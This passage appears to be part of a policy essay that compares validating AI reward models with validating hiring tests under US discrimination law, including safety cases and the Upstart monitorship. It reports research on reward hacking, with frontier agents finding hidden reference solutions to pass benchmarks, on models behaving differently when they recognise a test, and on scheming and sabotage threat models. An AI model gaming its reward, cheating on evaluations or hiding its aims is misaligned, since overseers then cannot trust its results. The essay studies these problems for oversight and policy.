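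Aouad and colleagues tested this on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard of truth. The predicted curve accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the best result each reward model could produce. If improvement were exactly proportional to √log *M*, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only 40%. They did not test human preferences or full reinforcement learning, and the exact limit depends on how well comparisons about one question carry over to another. An auditor therefore can't calculate a safe *K* from *M*, but can be suspicious of a developer that keeps training harder on the same ratings.

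### Accuracy is not enough for training

A reward model can also be unsuitable for training even if it makes no large errors. If it gives an honest reply 3.01 stars and a misleading one 3.00, it ranks them correctly, and a retailer that sends the higher-scoring reply will send the honest one. But training responds to the size of the difference, which is tiny here.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that training is slow whenever a reward model gives similar scores to the replies a language model is likely to write, no matter how accurately it ranks them. They then built a reward model that ranked every pair of replies correctly but gave them similar scores. A language model trained on it improved more slowly than models trained on less accurate rewards. But a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best for choosing among *n* finished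 replies.

Their results also show that the evidence should cover replies written by the language model being trained. One reward model ranked 76% of pairs correctly on a standard collection of replies, but only 59% of pairs written by the language model itself. Another ranked 63% correctly on the standard collection and 66% on the language model's own replies. Reward models that did well on the standard collection but badly on the model's own replies trained language models poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. The best reward model also differed from one language model to another, so a developer cannot assume that a reward that worked for one chatbot will work for its replacement.

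An average can also hide a weak spot. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one altered to exploit the reward model. The models' averages for scoring the good answer higher ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%. But on one type of alteration, called hedge stripping, one model did so only 21% of the time, well below chance. As the name suggests, this alteration removes expressions of doubt, so the fault would matter to a customer who is promised a refund that only "may" be possible. Training the chatbot on such a reward model would push it towards answers like this, because they earn reward they don't deserve.

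### Reward hacking in frontier models

The strongest current AI systems are more capable of finding such weaknesses than the models Gao and colleagues studied. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 attempts by AI agents that had passed tasks in five benchmarks. They counted an attempt as a confirmed violation only if they found a concrete way around the task, evidence that the agent chose it knowingly, and a connection to the grade. Most violations involved finding a reference solution that the agent was not supposed to see. These are the results for one benchmark of programming tasks, SWE-Bench Pro:

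| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a confirmed violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

A pass by GPT-5.1 was nearly always evidence of programming skill, but a pass by GPT-5.6 Sol usually was not. Anyone who validated the benchmark on the older model and then used it to judge or train the newer one would have been badly misled.

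The sharp fall in the two latest models is good news, but Luo and colleagues do not attribute it to better alignment, because the models did not all have the same access to files and the internet. It is also hard to judge whether an attempt is legitimate. Two of the researchers classified 39 attempts by hand and agreed on 87% of them, which is only a quarter of the way from the agreement expected by chance to perfect agreement.

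Other measurements from 2026 vary just as widely. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares the 13.9% with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a sibling model without the same reinforcement learning. It treats the gap as suggestive evidence about the effect of training in that family, and warns against pooling rates from different tests. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 text games with planted loopholes and found that a model's tendency to cheat in one setting did not predict whether it would cheat in another. If that holds for customer service, a model that answers delivery questions without cheating may still cheat on refunds.

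A clean record early in training may be little reassurance either. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), researchers probed models at successive stages of training for signs that they had picked up on the faults in their reward. Models that hacked the reward less than 5% of the time but scored high on this probe were hacking it 37% of the time a little later in training. Models that were already hacking it 15% to 30% of the time but scored low on the probe reached only 25%. An auditor who tested the chatbot once and counted only its current misbehaviour could approve it shortly before it got much worse.

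### People game tests too

A defender of the employment analogy can reply that hiring tests have the same weakness. Applicants buy practice books, and teachers drill pupils on the questions they expect. Both can raise scores without improving the ability the test is supposed to measure.

The Uniform Guidelines address an objective's loss of validity under optimisation only indirectly. Under the Guidelines, employers should generally not select people for skills that new employees learn in a brief orientation, if doing so has an adverse impact. Employers may also take reasonable steps to keep a test secure, but must give candidates a reasonable opportunity to retake it.

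Retaking a test is an example of choosing the best of *n*. Suppose luck moves an applicant's score up or down with a standard deviation of 5 points. An applicant who takes the test three times and submits the best result gains an average of 4.2 points without learning anything. Coaching raises the score further, and it may also teach the applicant something useful, just as training on ratings may teach a chatbot something useful.

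The difference is therefore partly one of degree, but the degree matters a great deal. Choosing the best of three applies very mild pressure compared with choosing the best of 60,000, or with a training run that adjusts the chatbot after every batch of scores. Teaching to the test is closer to a training run, since schools change their lessons each year in response to the results. But those changes come only once a year, and teachers, parents and their own interests also influence what pupils learn.

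Unlike an employer, who can hide test questions from applicants, a developer can't hide the reward from the training that uses it. But the developer can keep the outcome measure out of training. If the refund records never influence the chatbot's training, they remain a fair test of the chatbot.

Finally, an employer doesn't usually coach its own applicants and may not know who has had coaching. A developer applies the optimisation pressure itself and can record how much it applies, so it is reasonable to require more of the developer than the guidelines require of an employer.

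### Validity up to a stated pressure

A rule for AI objectives should require the deployer to say how much optimisation its evidence covers. The retailer, or its developer, could save several versions of the chatbot from a single training run and compare what happened to customers who used each one. The figures below are invented, except for the 27 extra misled customers and 20 extra solved problems per thousand in the first and last rows, which come from the earlier examples.

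| Average predicted rating | Problems solved per 1,000 refund conversations | Customers misled per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 (before training on ratings) | 600 | 15 |
| 3.9 | 645 | 17 |
| 4.2 | 660 | 20 |
| 4.6 | 620 | 42 |

The chatbot solved more problems as its predicted rating rose to 4.2 stars. Beyond that point, the rating kept rising, but the chatbot helped fewer customers and misled twice as many. The retailer could claim that its reward is valid for training this chatbot by this method up to an average of 4.2 predicted stars, but not for the version it deployed at 4.6.

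An 80% chance of detecting the drop from 660 to 620 would require about 2,300 refund conversations per version. That is a lot for staff to read but not for a computer checking payment records.

The limit could be stated as a KL divergence, but Gao and colleagues advise against using that measure to compare training methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used far more divergence than choosing the best of *n* did to get the same effect. The two methods looked more alike when compared by the reward reached. A developer should report both the divergence and the reward, together with the training method and the starting model.

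The rule should also require evidence about outcomes from the trained system, because rechecking the reward model is not enough and can give a confusing result. In the example with normally distributed errors, the correlation between reward and true value is 0.50 among all replies but only about 0.30 among replies that had the highest reward of 16. The correlation is lower because the rewards of these replies lie closer together, yet the replies are much better than average. An auditor who saw only the lower correlation might think the reward had failed. Comparing how many customers each version helped and misled avoids this mistake.

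### When a validation study goes out of date

The Uniform Guidelines set no expiry date for a validation study. They advise employers to consider all the circumstances, including changes in the job and in the labour market. This is sensible for boiler operators, whose work changes over years, but a developer can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight.

For an AI objective, the study should therefore be reviewed whenever the deployer changes something that could alter what the system does to earn its reward. A new underlying model, further training, different reward weights or access to new tools would all require a review. A change in customers would too, as it does under the guidelines, but correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt would not.

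Repairs also need a fresh test. In one of the three repairs that Luo and colleagues followed, the fix blocked the recorded method an agent had used to reach a hidden answer, so repeating that method suggested the problem was solved. When agents tried the task afresh, one attempt in seven found another copy of the answer. Similarly, a retailer that stops its chatbot from saying "your refund is on its way" should expect it to imply the same thing in other ways, and should count misled customers again.

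Developers will object that they update their models too often to finish a full study each time. The guidelines contain a workable solution to a similar problem. An employer may keep using a test that its evidence does not yet fully support if it already has substantial evidence of validity and has a study under way that should supply the rest within a reasonable time. If the study fails to show validity, the employer can't use this permission as a defence.

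Under this approach, the retailer could release an updated chatbot based on the last study and a quick check of refund conversations, then watch the payment records for a few weeks. The retailer would bear the risk that the new version is worse. That is fair when the retailer can compensate a misled customer afterwards, but a chatbot that advises on medicines should pass the full check before release.

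## Searching for an equally useful objective that does less harm

Suppose the furniture retailer proves that training on star ratings, up to a stated limit, helps its chatbot solve customers' problems. Under the three-step rule, workers can still defeat a well-validated test at the third step by proposing a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. By analogy, the retailer would have to replace star ratings if another reward were about as useful and misled fewer customers.

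### Who has to search

After *Griggs*, some federal courts made employers responsible for searching for less harmful alternatives. In *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971), an appeals court required employers to show that no acceptable alternative would serve the purpose equally well with less racial impact, and held that some extra administrative cost did not justify rejecting an alternative. In *Albemarle* (1975), the Supreme Court remarked in passing that the complaining party could try to prove that an alternative existed, and Congress adopted that approach in 1991.

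The 1991 Act does not specify how good the alternative has to be. It refers to the law "as it existed on June 4, 1989", the day before the Court decided *Wards Cove*. That decision required an alternative to be as effective as the employer's own practice, taking cost into account. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) infer in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that Congress rejected this standard, and that an alternative may therefore perform slightly differently or cost somewhat more. But the law was already unsettled on June 4. Some courts have since required an "equally effective" alternative, while the EEOC has suggested "comparably effective".

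Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer conducting a validity study should make a reasonable effort to find and investigate suitable procedures with less adverse impact. The Office of Legal Counsel instead leaves the search to the complaining party, whose alternative must work equally well at no extra cost. The Office reasons that an employer who refuses an alternative with no drawbacks may well want the disparity, while one who refuses a more expensive alternative probably wants to save money. This reasoning makes sense if the purpose is to detect hidden intent. But the Office partly bases its standard on *Wards Cove*, the decision Congress meant to exclude when it chose the date.

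Plaintiffs have almost never succeeded at this step. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Less Discriminatory Alternative*, King and Wang report that only a handful of Title VII cases reached it in nearly sixty years, and they found none that the plaintiff won. In *Contreras v. City of Los Angeles* (1981), Hispanic auditors had expert evidence that oral interviews would disadvantage them less than a written exam, but no evidence that interviews would meet the city's standards for hiring on merit. In *Clady v. County of Los Angeles* (1985), a fire chief testified that recruits hired under an earlier quota system were just as competent, but the plaintiffs lost, partly because the county's new procedure was more cost-efficient. King and Wang, whose firm, Littler Mendelson, represents employers, nonetheless call the plaintiffs' search "fruitless" and attribute this to a lack of data, money and expertise.

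### Equally accurate models with different effects

For predictive models, an equally useful but less harmful alternative usually exists because of **model multiplicity**, which means that many models can be equally accurate overall but make different mistakes. Suppose a bank assesses 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group would repay a loan. One model approves all 50 men who would repay and 20 who would not, but only 30 of the women who would repay and none of the women who would not. It makes 40 mistakes and approves 70% of men and 30% of women. Another model approves 40 people who would repay and 10 who would not in each group. It also makes 40 mistakes, but approves 50% of men and 50% of women.

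In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue that a less discriminatory model of equal accuracy almost always exists, but that developers who compare models only on accuracy are unlikely to find it. They cite a study in which Amanda Coston and two colleagues examined a tool for assessing criminal risk and found models whose accuracy was within 1% of the original's and whose racial disparity in selection rates was more than 10% lower. In another example, on US tax audits, researchers used the same data but reduced disparate impact by changing the objective from predicting whether a taxpayer had committed fraud to predicting how much money an audit would recover.

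Different rewards may also be about equally useful, since nine of the reward models in Malik and colleagues' experiment gave similar training results. But Malik and colleagues did not test whether the resulting language models differed in how much harm they did, and a less harmful reward may not exist.

Black and colleagues conclude that employers, lenders and landlords should have to search for less discriminatory alternatives before they deploy a model. They argue that a model is hardly "necessary" if a reasonable search would have found an equally good one with less disparate impact. The search would become part of the defendant's burden at the second step, and plaintiffs could still propose an alternative the defendant had missed. The defendant would not have to try every possible model, but it would have to record why it stopped looking. It could not cite money already spent on its existing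 model as an excuse, and a more severe disparity would require a more expensive search.

Matthew Scherer, Allan King and Marko Mrkonich argued in 2019 that it would be unfair to hold an employer liable for failing to find a less discriminatory model it did not know about. They would let plaintiffs win only if the employer had considered such a model and rejected it. But an employer could then avoid liability by never looking for one.

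Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, doubts that a defendant can be trusted to carry out a costly search against its own interest. Fagan thinks that if plaintiffs can get data for testing, they are best placed to keep defendants honest. This could work for a small lending model, which an expert can rebuild from the data. For a chatbot, a complainant would need the developer to do the training, but could still suggest which rewards to try.

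### Limits on what a search can find

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) calculates when fairness has to reduce accuracy. Defendants sometimes argue that it always does. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women would repay a loan. A perfect model would approve 60% of men and 40% of women, so removing the gap would require mistakes. It would take at least 20, such as refusing 20 men who would repay, and a model that made only those mistakes would judge 90% of applicants correctly. If the bank considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, any model that is right 90% of the time or less therefore has an alternative with no gap that is at least as accurate. Few models of human behaviour are more accurate than that. This proves that the alternative exists, but constructing it requires knowing who will repay.

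Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Finding a model that is nearly as good is much easier, at least for a developer with full information about the population. A developer could therefore reasonably object to a duty to find the best model, but not to a duty to find a substantial improvement where one exists.

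To test a simple search, the researchers trained 10,000 variants of each of several models by resampling the training data or changing the random seed. They then repeatedly drew up to 100 variants, chose the one with the smallest gap between groups on one set of data, and tested it on another. On a dataset for predicting whether people earn more than $50,000, the chosen decision trees had a gap 4.5 percentage points smaller than average, with no significant loss of usefulness. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, resampling reduced the gap by about one point and slightly improved usefulness. On a much smaller dataset about German borrowers, where the gap was already tiny, no method produced a significant improvement.

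Even when the search worked, it often missed the best variant. With resampled random forests on the income data, the chosen variant had the smallest gap on new data only 37% of the time. An honest developer will therefore often reject a model that later turns out to be less discriminatory. For this reason, Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing firms for considering and rejecting such models, which is another reason to doubt the 2019 proposal.

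### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart, which uses machine learning to assess applicants for consumer loans, has been through such a search in public. Its model used unusual information, including borrowers' education, and civil rights groups worried that this would disadvantage Black applicants. In December 2020 Upstart made an agreement with two organisations, including the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), which published the text. The agreement appointed the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor for two years from the firm's first report. The CFPB, the federal consumer-finance regulator, also required Upstart to research less discriminatory models.

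The monitor, Relman Colfax, found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants significantly less often than non-Hispanic white applicants. It found no quantitative evidence that any input was a close proxy for race or another protected characteristic. *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse and Offers Guidance* (2024), a press release from the other party, the Student Borrower Protection Center, adds that the monitor found no disparities in pricing. Upstart defended the model by saying that it predicted default and early repayment, both of which cost lenders money.

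The monitor then trained alternatives with different combinations of the original inputs and different training settings. Black and colleagues, two of whom advised the Legal Defense Fund during the monitorship, describe how it decided whether an alternative was accurate enough. Upstart tested its model on five different divisions of its data, so the average error had a margin of uncertainty. On Upstart's own scale, that margin was about 10 points either way at 68% confidence and 20 points at 95%. The monitor reasoned that Upstart already accepted this uncertainty, so an alternative within the range probably served Upstart's purpose about as well.

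One alternative significantly reduced the approval gaps for Black and Hispanic applicants and stayed within the 10-point range. Another reduced them further but stayed within only the 20-point range. Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was finished, so Relman Colfax recommended applying the search method to the current and later models instead of adopting a particular alternative. Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but not this one, saying that it would "unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models". The monitorship ended in March 2024 with the parties still disagreeing about how to judge equal performance, though they agreed that regulators should provide guidance.

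Upstart's objection has some merit. Black and colleagues illustrate the average with five invented errors: 1,000, 1,010, 980, 1,012 and 1,018, which average 1,004. Suppose an alternative's errors were eight points higher in every test. Its average of 1,012 would be within the 10-point range, even though it did worse all five times. Using uncertainty as the margin also makes a lender with less data accept a larger possible loss of accuracy. But a consistent loss of eight points may still be too small to matter. To find out, the parties would have needed to estimate its cost in unpaid loans and agree on how much was acceptable.

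### A margin rule for objectives

For AI objectives, the rule could state this acceptable loss openly. Let *V*(*o*) be the measured value of a candidate objective *o*, *H*(*o*) its measured harm, and *V*\* the highest value among the candidates. For a margin *e*, the rule is:

choose the *o* with the lowest *H*(*o*) among those with *V*(*o*) ≥ *V*\* − *e*.

The retailer has to measure each objective's value by the intended outcome. If it measured value in predicted stars, the star reward would have an unfair advantage over every alternative. The search for a lending model is different because all the candidates usually predict the same thing, so accuracy can serve as a common measure.

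In the following invented example, the retailer compares four reward designs by their results in 1,000 refund conversations each.

| Reward design | Problems solved | Customers misled |
|---|---|---|
| Current: stars, trained to an average of 4.6 | 620 | 42 |
| Early stop: stars, trained to an average of 4.2 | 660 | 20 |
| Delayed: stars that customers give three weeks later | 650 | 12 |
| Penalty: stars, minus a penalty for false hints about refunds | 625 | 5 |

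The highest value is 660. If *e* is less than 10, only the early stop qualifies. From 10 up to 35, the delayed ratings also qualify and are preferred because they mislead fewer customers. At 35 or more, the penalty is preferred. The current design fails at any margin because all three alternatives solve more problems and mislead fewer customers.

Employment law would require comparing each alternative with the current practice rather than with the best candidate. All three alternatives are at least as useful as the current design, so a complainant could demand the penalty even under a strict requirement of equal effectiveness, if it cost no more. Customers would then have 35 fewer problems solved than with the early stop, a loss that comparing with the best candidate reveals.

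### What can vary and what each trial costs

The designs in the example differ in several ways, and some are much cheaper to test than others.

| What varies | Example | What a trial needs |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of training | Stop at 4.2 stars | A saved earlier version, with no retraining |
| Weights | Halve the weight on stars | A new training run |
| Penalties | Subtract points for false hints | A way to detect false hints, then a new run |
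| Outcome measure | Reward refunds that match what the chatbot promised | New data and a new reward model, then a new run |
| Time horizon | Ask for ratings after three weeks | The same, plus the wait for ratings |

Black and colleagues expect the extra computation to cost little for the relatively simple models common in lending and hiring, but it costs more for a chatbot. For each token, or piece of a word, training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter, writing takes two, and scoring takes two, for a total of 10. If the chatbot and its reward model each have 70 billion parameters and a run uses a billion tokens, the run takes 10 × 70 billion × 1 billion, or 7 × 10²⁰, operations. A chip that performs 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 650 hours, which costs about $2,000 at $3 an hour. The real bill could be several times higher because chips are less efficient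 at writing replies than at training. If the models and the number of tokens were both ten times larger, the cost would be 100 times higher, or $200,000.

In the example, only the delayed ratings and the penalty need new runs. If the developer trains each design three times to allow for chance, the six runs cost about $12,000 for the smaller model and $1.2 million for the larger one, excluding staff. The extra customers misled under the star reward lost $54,000 a year at one retailer. Preventing that loss could justify the smaller search but not the larger one. A developer that supplies the same chatbot to 100 similar retailers could justify both, so the duty to search should fall mainly on the developer.

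The developer could narrow the field without retraining the full chatbot with every candidate reward. One way is to use each reward to pick the best of 16 replies from the existing chatbot, which requires no retraining and would expose a reward that gives false hints high scores. But a reward that picks good replies may still give bad results when used for training, so the developer would have to retrain the chatbot with the finalists. The same is true after trials on a smaller chatbot, since the best reward for one model may not be the best for another.

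### Does the margin hide a value judgement?

Moving from the early stop to the delayed ratings gives up 10 solved problems to spare 8 customers from being misled, or 1.25 problems per customer. Moving on to the penalty gives up another 25 to spare 7 more, or about 3.6 problems per customer. A regulator who sets *e* at 35 accepts both exchanges, perhaps without having calculated either. The margin also doesn't depend on how much harm the retailer avoids. With *e* at 35, the retailer would have to give up 25 solved problems even to spare a single customer.

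An alternative is to choose the objective with the highest *V* − *wH*, where *w* is the number of solved problems someone would give up to prevent one customer from being misled. The early stop scores highest if *w* is below 1.25, the delayed ratings if it is between 1.25 and about 3.6, and the penalty if it is above that. This makes the judgement explicit, but people have to agree at least roughly on *w*, and a margin is easier to write into a rule and to check.

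Setting the margin at zero is also a judgement, because it means the retailer may not give up even one solved problem, however many customers that would spare from being misled. The Office of Legal Counsel's reason for demanding equal effectiveness does not apply when a chatbot misleads people by accident. A regulator should therefore set the margin before the trials, after hearing from both the retailer and its customers, and publish the resulting trade-off between problems solved and customers misled. If the retailer set the margin after seeing the results, it could choose whichever one favoured the design it already wanted.

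### Improvements that are only luck

The best of many reward designs may look good only by chance, like the best of 20 useless hiring tests. Suppose 20 designs each mislead about 20 customers per thousand conversations, and the developer tests each on 1,000 conversations. On average, the best of them will mislead only about 12 customers in its test, an apparent 40% reduction in harm. In another 1,000 conversations, it would mislead about 20.

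As with hiring tests, the remedy is to measure the winning design on data that was not used to train or choose it, as Laufer and colleagues did. The developer can use that data only once, because testing other designs on it until one passes would make it part of the selection.

Chance also affects the measurement of value. If 20 designs all solve 650 problems per thousand and each is tested on 1,000 conversations, the top scorer will on average appear to solve about 678. A margin of 10 would then exclude most of the others, although they are just as good. The retailer would need about 35,000 conversations per design to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 660 and 650 at the usual 5% level. It has only 100,000 refund conversations a year, too few to test all four designs that precisely. Detecting the difference between 660 and 625 would take only about 2,900 per design.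 The retailer should therefore not use a margin smaller than the difference it can reliably detect.

Courts have a harder problem, because by the time of a trial both sides may have seen all the data. Laufer and colleagues show how easily a plaintiff could exploit this. A useless rule that approves everyone who repaid in the lender's old data, and everyone in the newer data, is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no gap on the new. They conclude that a court must ask whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to work on future applicants, and should be more suspicious of a complicated model than a simple one. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a formal statistical test that regulators with limited data can use to assess whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

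The retailer can get new data on its chatbot more easily than a lender can on its loans. Repayment takes years, and a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The retailer can run a randomised trial of the old and new chatbots next month and check the results against its payment records.

These new results should determine which reward the retailer uses from now on, but they are a poor basis for blaming the developer. In an example from Laufer and colleagues, a firm chooses between two models that look equally good before deployment, and later data favours the one it rejected. The firm should switch, but it did nothing wrong by guessing. By the same reasoning, an auditor should judge the developer's original search by the data it had or could reasonably have collected at the time. Otherwise, any developer that tested several rewards could be at fault whenever one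 it rejected later happened to do better.

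## Safety cases as the written form of the justification

To judge a developer's choice of reward by the data the developer had at the time, an auditor needs a record from that time. Operators of British nuclear plants and oil platforms have to write such a record, called a **safety case**. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

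A safety case requires justification before any harm occurs, the reverse of the order in *Griggs*. Duke Power used its diploma rule for years and had to justify it only after workers showed whom it excluded. The operator of a nuclear plant must satisfy a regulator before building or running the plant. The regulator treats the plant as unsafe until the operator argues convincingly that it is safe.

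### How Britain came to require them

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the idea of a safety case to three accidents: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). The regulations that require them offshore date from 1992. Railways, aviation, carmakers and the armed forces use them too.

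Until then, operators had mostly demonstrated a plant's safety by showing that it followed set design rules. Critics objected that an operator could follow every rule without thinking through what might go wrong. In a safety case, the operator has to argue about outcomes, so following the rules is at most part of the evidence. The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Griggs* when it held that a professionally developed test must still be related to the job.

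### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Safety engineers base their arguments on a model that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in the 1950s. Suppose the furniture retailer randomly assigned customers to the version of its chatbot from before or after training on star ratings. The earlier version solved 600 problems per thousand refund conversations, and the later one solved 660. These figures are the data for the retailer's claim that training improved the chatbot. The retailer also needs a reason why the data support the claim, which Toulmin called a warrant. Here, the warrant is that customers assigned at random differ only by chance. The retailer may need to support the warrant as well, for instance with the assignment records.

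Engineers usually draw the whole argument as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation, the most common system, each claim branches into smaller claims until evidence can support them directly. A similar notation is called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. It is easy to leave out the argument that links evidence to a claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one AI safety case for attaching evidence directly to a claim about cyberattacks without such an argument. The retailer would make the same mistake if it used a table of correlations to support the claim "helpful" without explaining how the correlations support it.

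A **defeater** is a stated reason why an argument might fail. Some defeaters rebut a claim by supporting the opposite conclusion, as payment records might if they showed that the chatbot promised refunds that never came. Others undercut a claim by removing its support. If the staff who judged the replies could see the predicted ratings, the study would no longer be a reason to think the replies were good, though they might still be. The retailer should respond to the first defeater by changing the reward and to the second by repeating the study.

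### A small case for the star reward

The retailer's safety case might defend the claim that training on predicted star ratings, up to an average of 4.2 stars, is an acceptable objective for this version of the chatbot when it answers refund questions. Like Kane's validity argument, the case sets out each inference separately, but it also has to cover harm, alternatives and later changes.

| Supporting claim | Evidence the retailer needs | Possible defeater |
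|---|---|---|
| Solved problems and honest answers are the right outcomes | An analysis of what customers ask for, and outcome measures chosen before the study | Customers who gave up count as solved problems |
| The training code computes the intended reward | Scores for test replies from the code and reward model that the developer actually used | The accuracy checker gives vague replies full marks |
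| Better replies to the same message score higher | Independent judgements of several replies per message, on new data | Warm, misleading replies score highest |
| Training up to 4.2 stars improves results | Outcomes for customers randomly assigned to versions from before and after training | Customers in the trial had unusually easy questions |
| The added harm is acceptable | A count of misled customers, its margin of error and a limit set in advance | The trial was too small |
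| No other reward does less harm and is about as useful | Results for the alternatives, and the margin for comparing them | Delayed ratings mislead fewer customers |
| The other claims will stay true after release | Regular checks of payment records, and a list of changes that require a review | The supplier replaces the underlying model without notice |

Two of these claims are hard to support. In the earlier example, the chatbot misled 15 customers per thousand before training and 20 per thousand at an average of 4.2 stars. If each figure comes from 1,000 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about 6 fewer misled customers per thousand to 16 more. If the limit is 10 more per thousand, these figures would not let complainants prove that the increase exceeds it or let the retailer prove that it doesn't. The retailer would therefore not yet have permission to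 deploy under a rule that requires a safety case, whereas it would not have to justify the chatbot under a rule that applies only once harm is shown. If the difference stayed at 5 per thousand, the retailer would need about 5,300 conversations per version to bring the top of the interval down to 10.

The retailer's claim about alternatives could fail even with more data. It fails if the regulator sets the margin at 10 solved problems per thousand, because delayed ratings are then preferred to the early stop at 4.2 stars, as in the earlier comparison.

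### The first proposals for frontier AI

In 2024, researchers began to adapt safety cases to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that an AI system is safe, comparing the system to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or doesn't steal (trustworthiness). The fourth argument is that the head of a security service says the diamond is safe (deference, which for AI means trusting the advice of another AI system). Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on inability first and to need the other arguments as systems become more powerful.

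They are concerned with catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Buhl and colleagues (2024) share this concern. In their example, a risk is unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more. The developer argues that the risk from its system is below this level because the system lacks certain dangerous capabilities.

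An inability argument does not require the developer to defend the objective. A chatbot too weak to help anyone build a weapon can still mislead customers about refunds. A trustworthiness argument comes closer, because it concerns what the system tends to do. But in the standard form that Clymer and colleagues describe, the developer tests the system's behaviour in many situations and argues that this behaviour will continue. The developer could do this without explaining why it chose the reward.

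### A sketch that defends the reward

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, imagines an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. Because the agent's answers are too difficult for people to check directly, the developer trains it through debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer, a judge decides which is right, and that decision determines their rewards.

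The sketch rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives mostly correct answers.
3. The error rate will not rise much after deployment, because training continues.
4. The remaining errors cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The second claim, that winning debates correlates with telling the truth, is a justification of the reward. The first concerns what the agent has learned. The developer would have to rule out the possibility that the agent avoided trying some successful strategies so that training would not reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues observe that evidence against this possibility is much more useful when the reward itself is sound, because an agent that explores fully under a bad reward may behave no better.

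To support the second claim, they compare debate with an imaginary procedure that would lay out every argument and counterargument and put each line of reasoning before a judge. Nobody could run this procedure in practice. The developer would have to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as the procedure, and then argue that the procedure's answers are mostly true. The imaginary procedure is therefore the outcome measure, and the criterion problem returns, because matching the procedure's answers is of little use if those answers are wrong.

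Buhl and colleagues list several ways this could happen. The judges may share a bias. Researchers may know things from long experience that they cannot set out as a chain of deductions. A debater may give a word different meanings in different parts of an argument, without any judge seeing both parts. Researchers could run trial debates in mathematics and compare the judges' decisions with known answers, but the results might not carry over to other subjects. Nobody knows how small the judges' systematic errors would have to be.

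The fourth claim depends on the stakes. Let *ρ* be the largest loss a single bad decision can cause, *k* the delay before retraining and *T* the number of decisions. With a perfect training objective, the total loss compared with an aligned system grows at most in proportion to *ρk*√*T*. The limit on the average loss per decision therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*, so four times as many decisions would halve it. But the developer still has to show that its objective is close enough to perfect.

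The sketch shows that a developer can build a safety case around a reward, but it is hypothetical. Buhl and colleagues leave some of the evidence blank and say that nobody can yet make a strong alignment argument on this basis. They also exclude questions that involve value judgements, which a retailer could not do because it has to decide how many misled customers are acceptable.

### Cases that customers cannot reuse

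Buhl and colleagues report that Google DeepMind has committed to writing safety cases for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to similar documents. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims of its own. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried to use this case on behalf of an imaginary robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its code.

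The case did not fit because it covered use inside Google and relied on Google's own oversight, which a customer does not get with the model. It also concerned severe harm, which reviewers took to mean losses above $1 billion, whereas the robotics company wanted to keep losses below $10 million. Some defeaters remained unresolved, such as the possibility that a model that recognised a test might behave differently during it. The team eventually decided to invest in better safeguards and evidence instead of deploying the agent.

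Google DeepMind's argument was mainly about inability, so it did not justify an objective. Barrett and colleagues say a safety case showing that a model is aligned in every setting would help customers, but they know of none. They recommend that developers supply each model with a reusable safety case that states the conditions under which the case holds and what the customer must do. Makers of components for cars and railways already supply cases of this kind.

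Such a case would help the furniture retailer only with the developer's part of the work. If the retailer had the model trained further on its customers' ratings, the developer's evidence would describe the model only as it was before that training.

### Choices made before deployment

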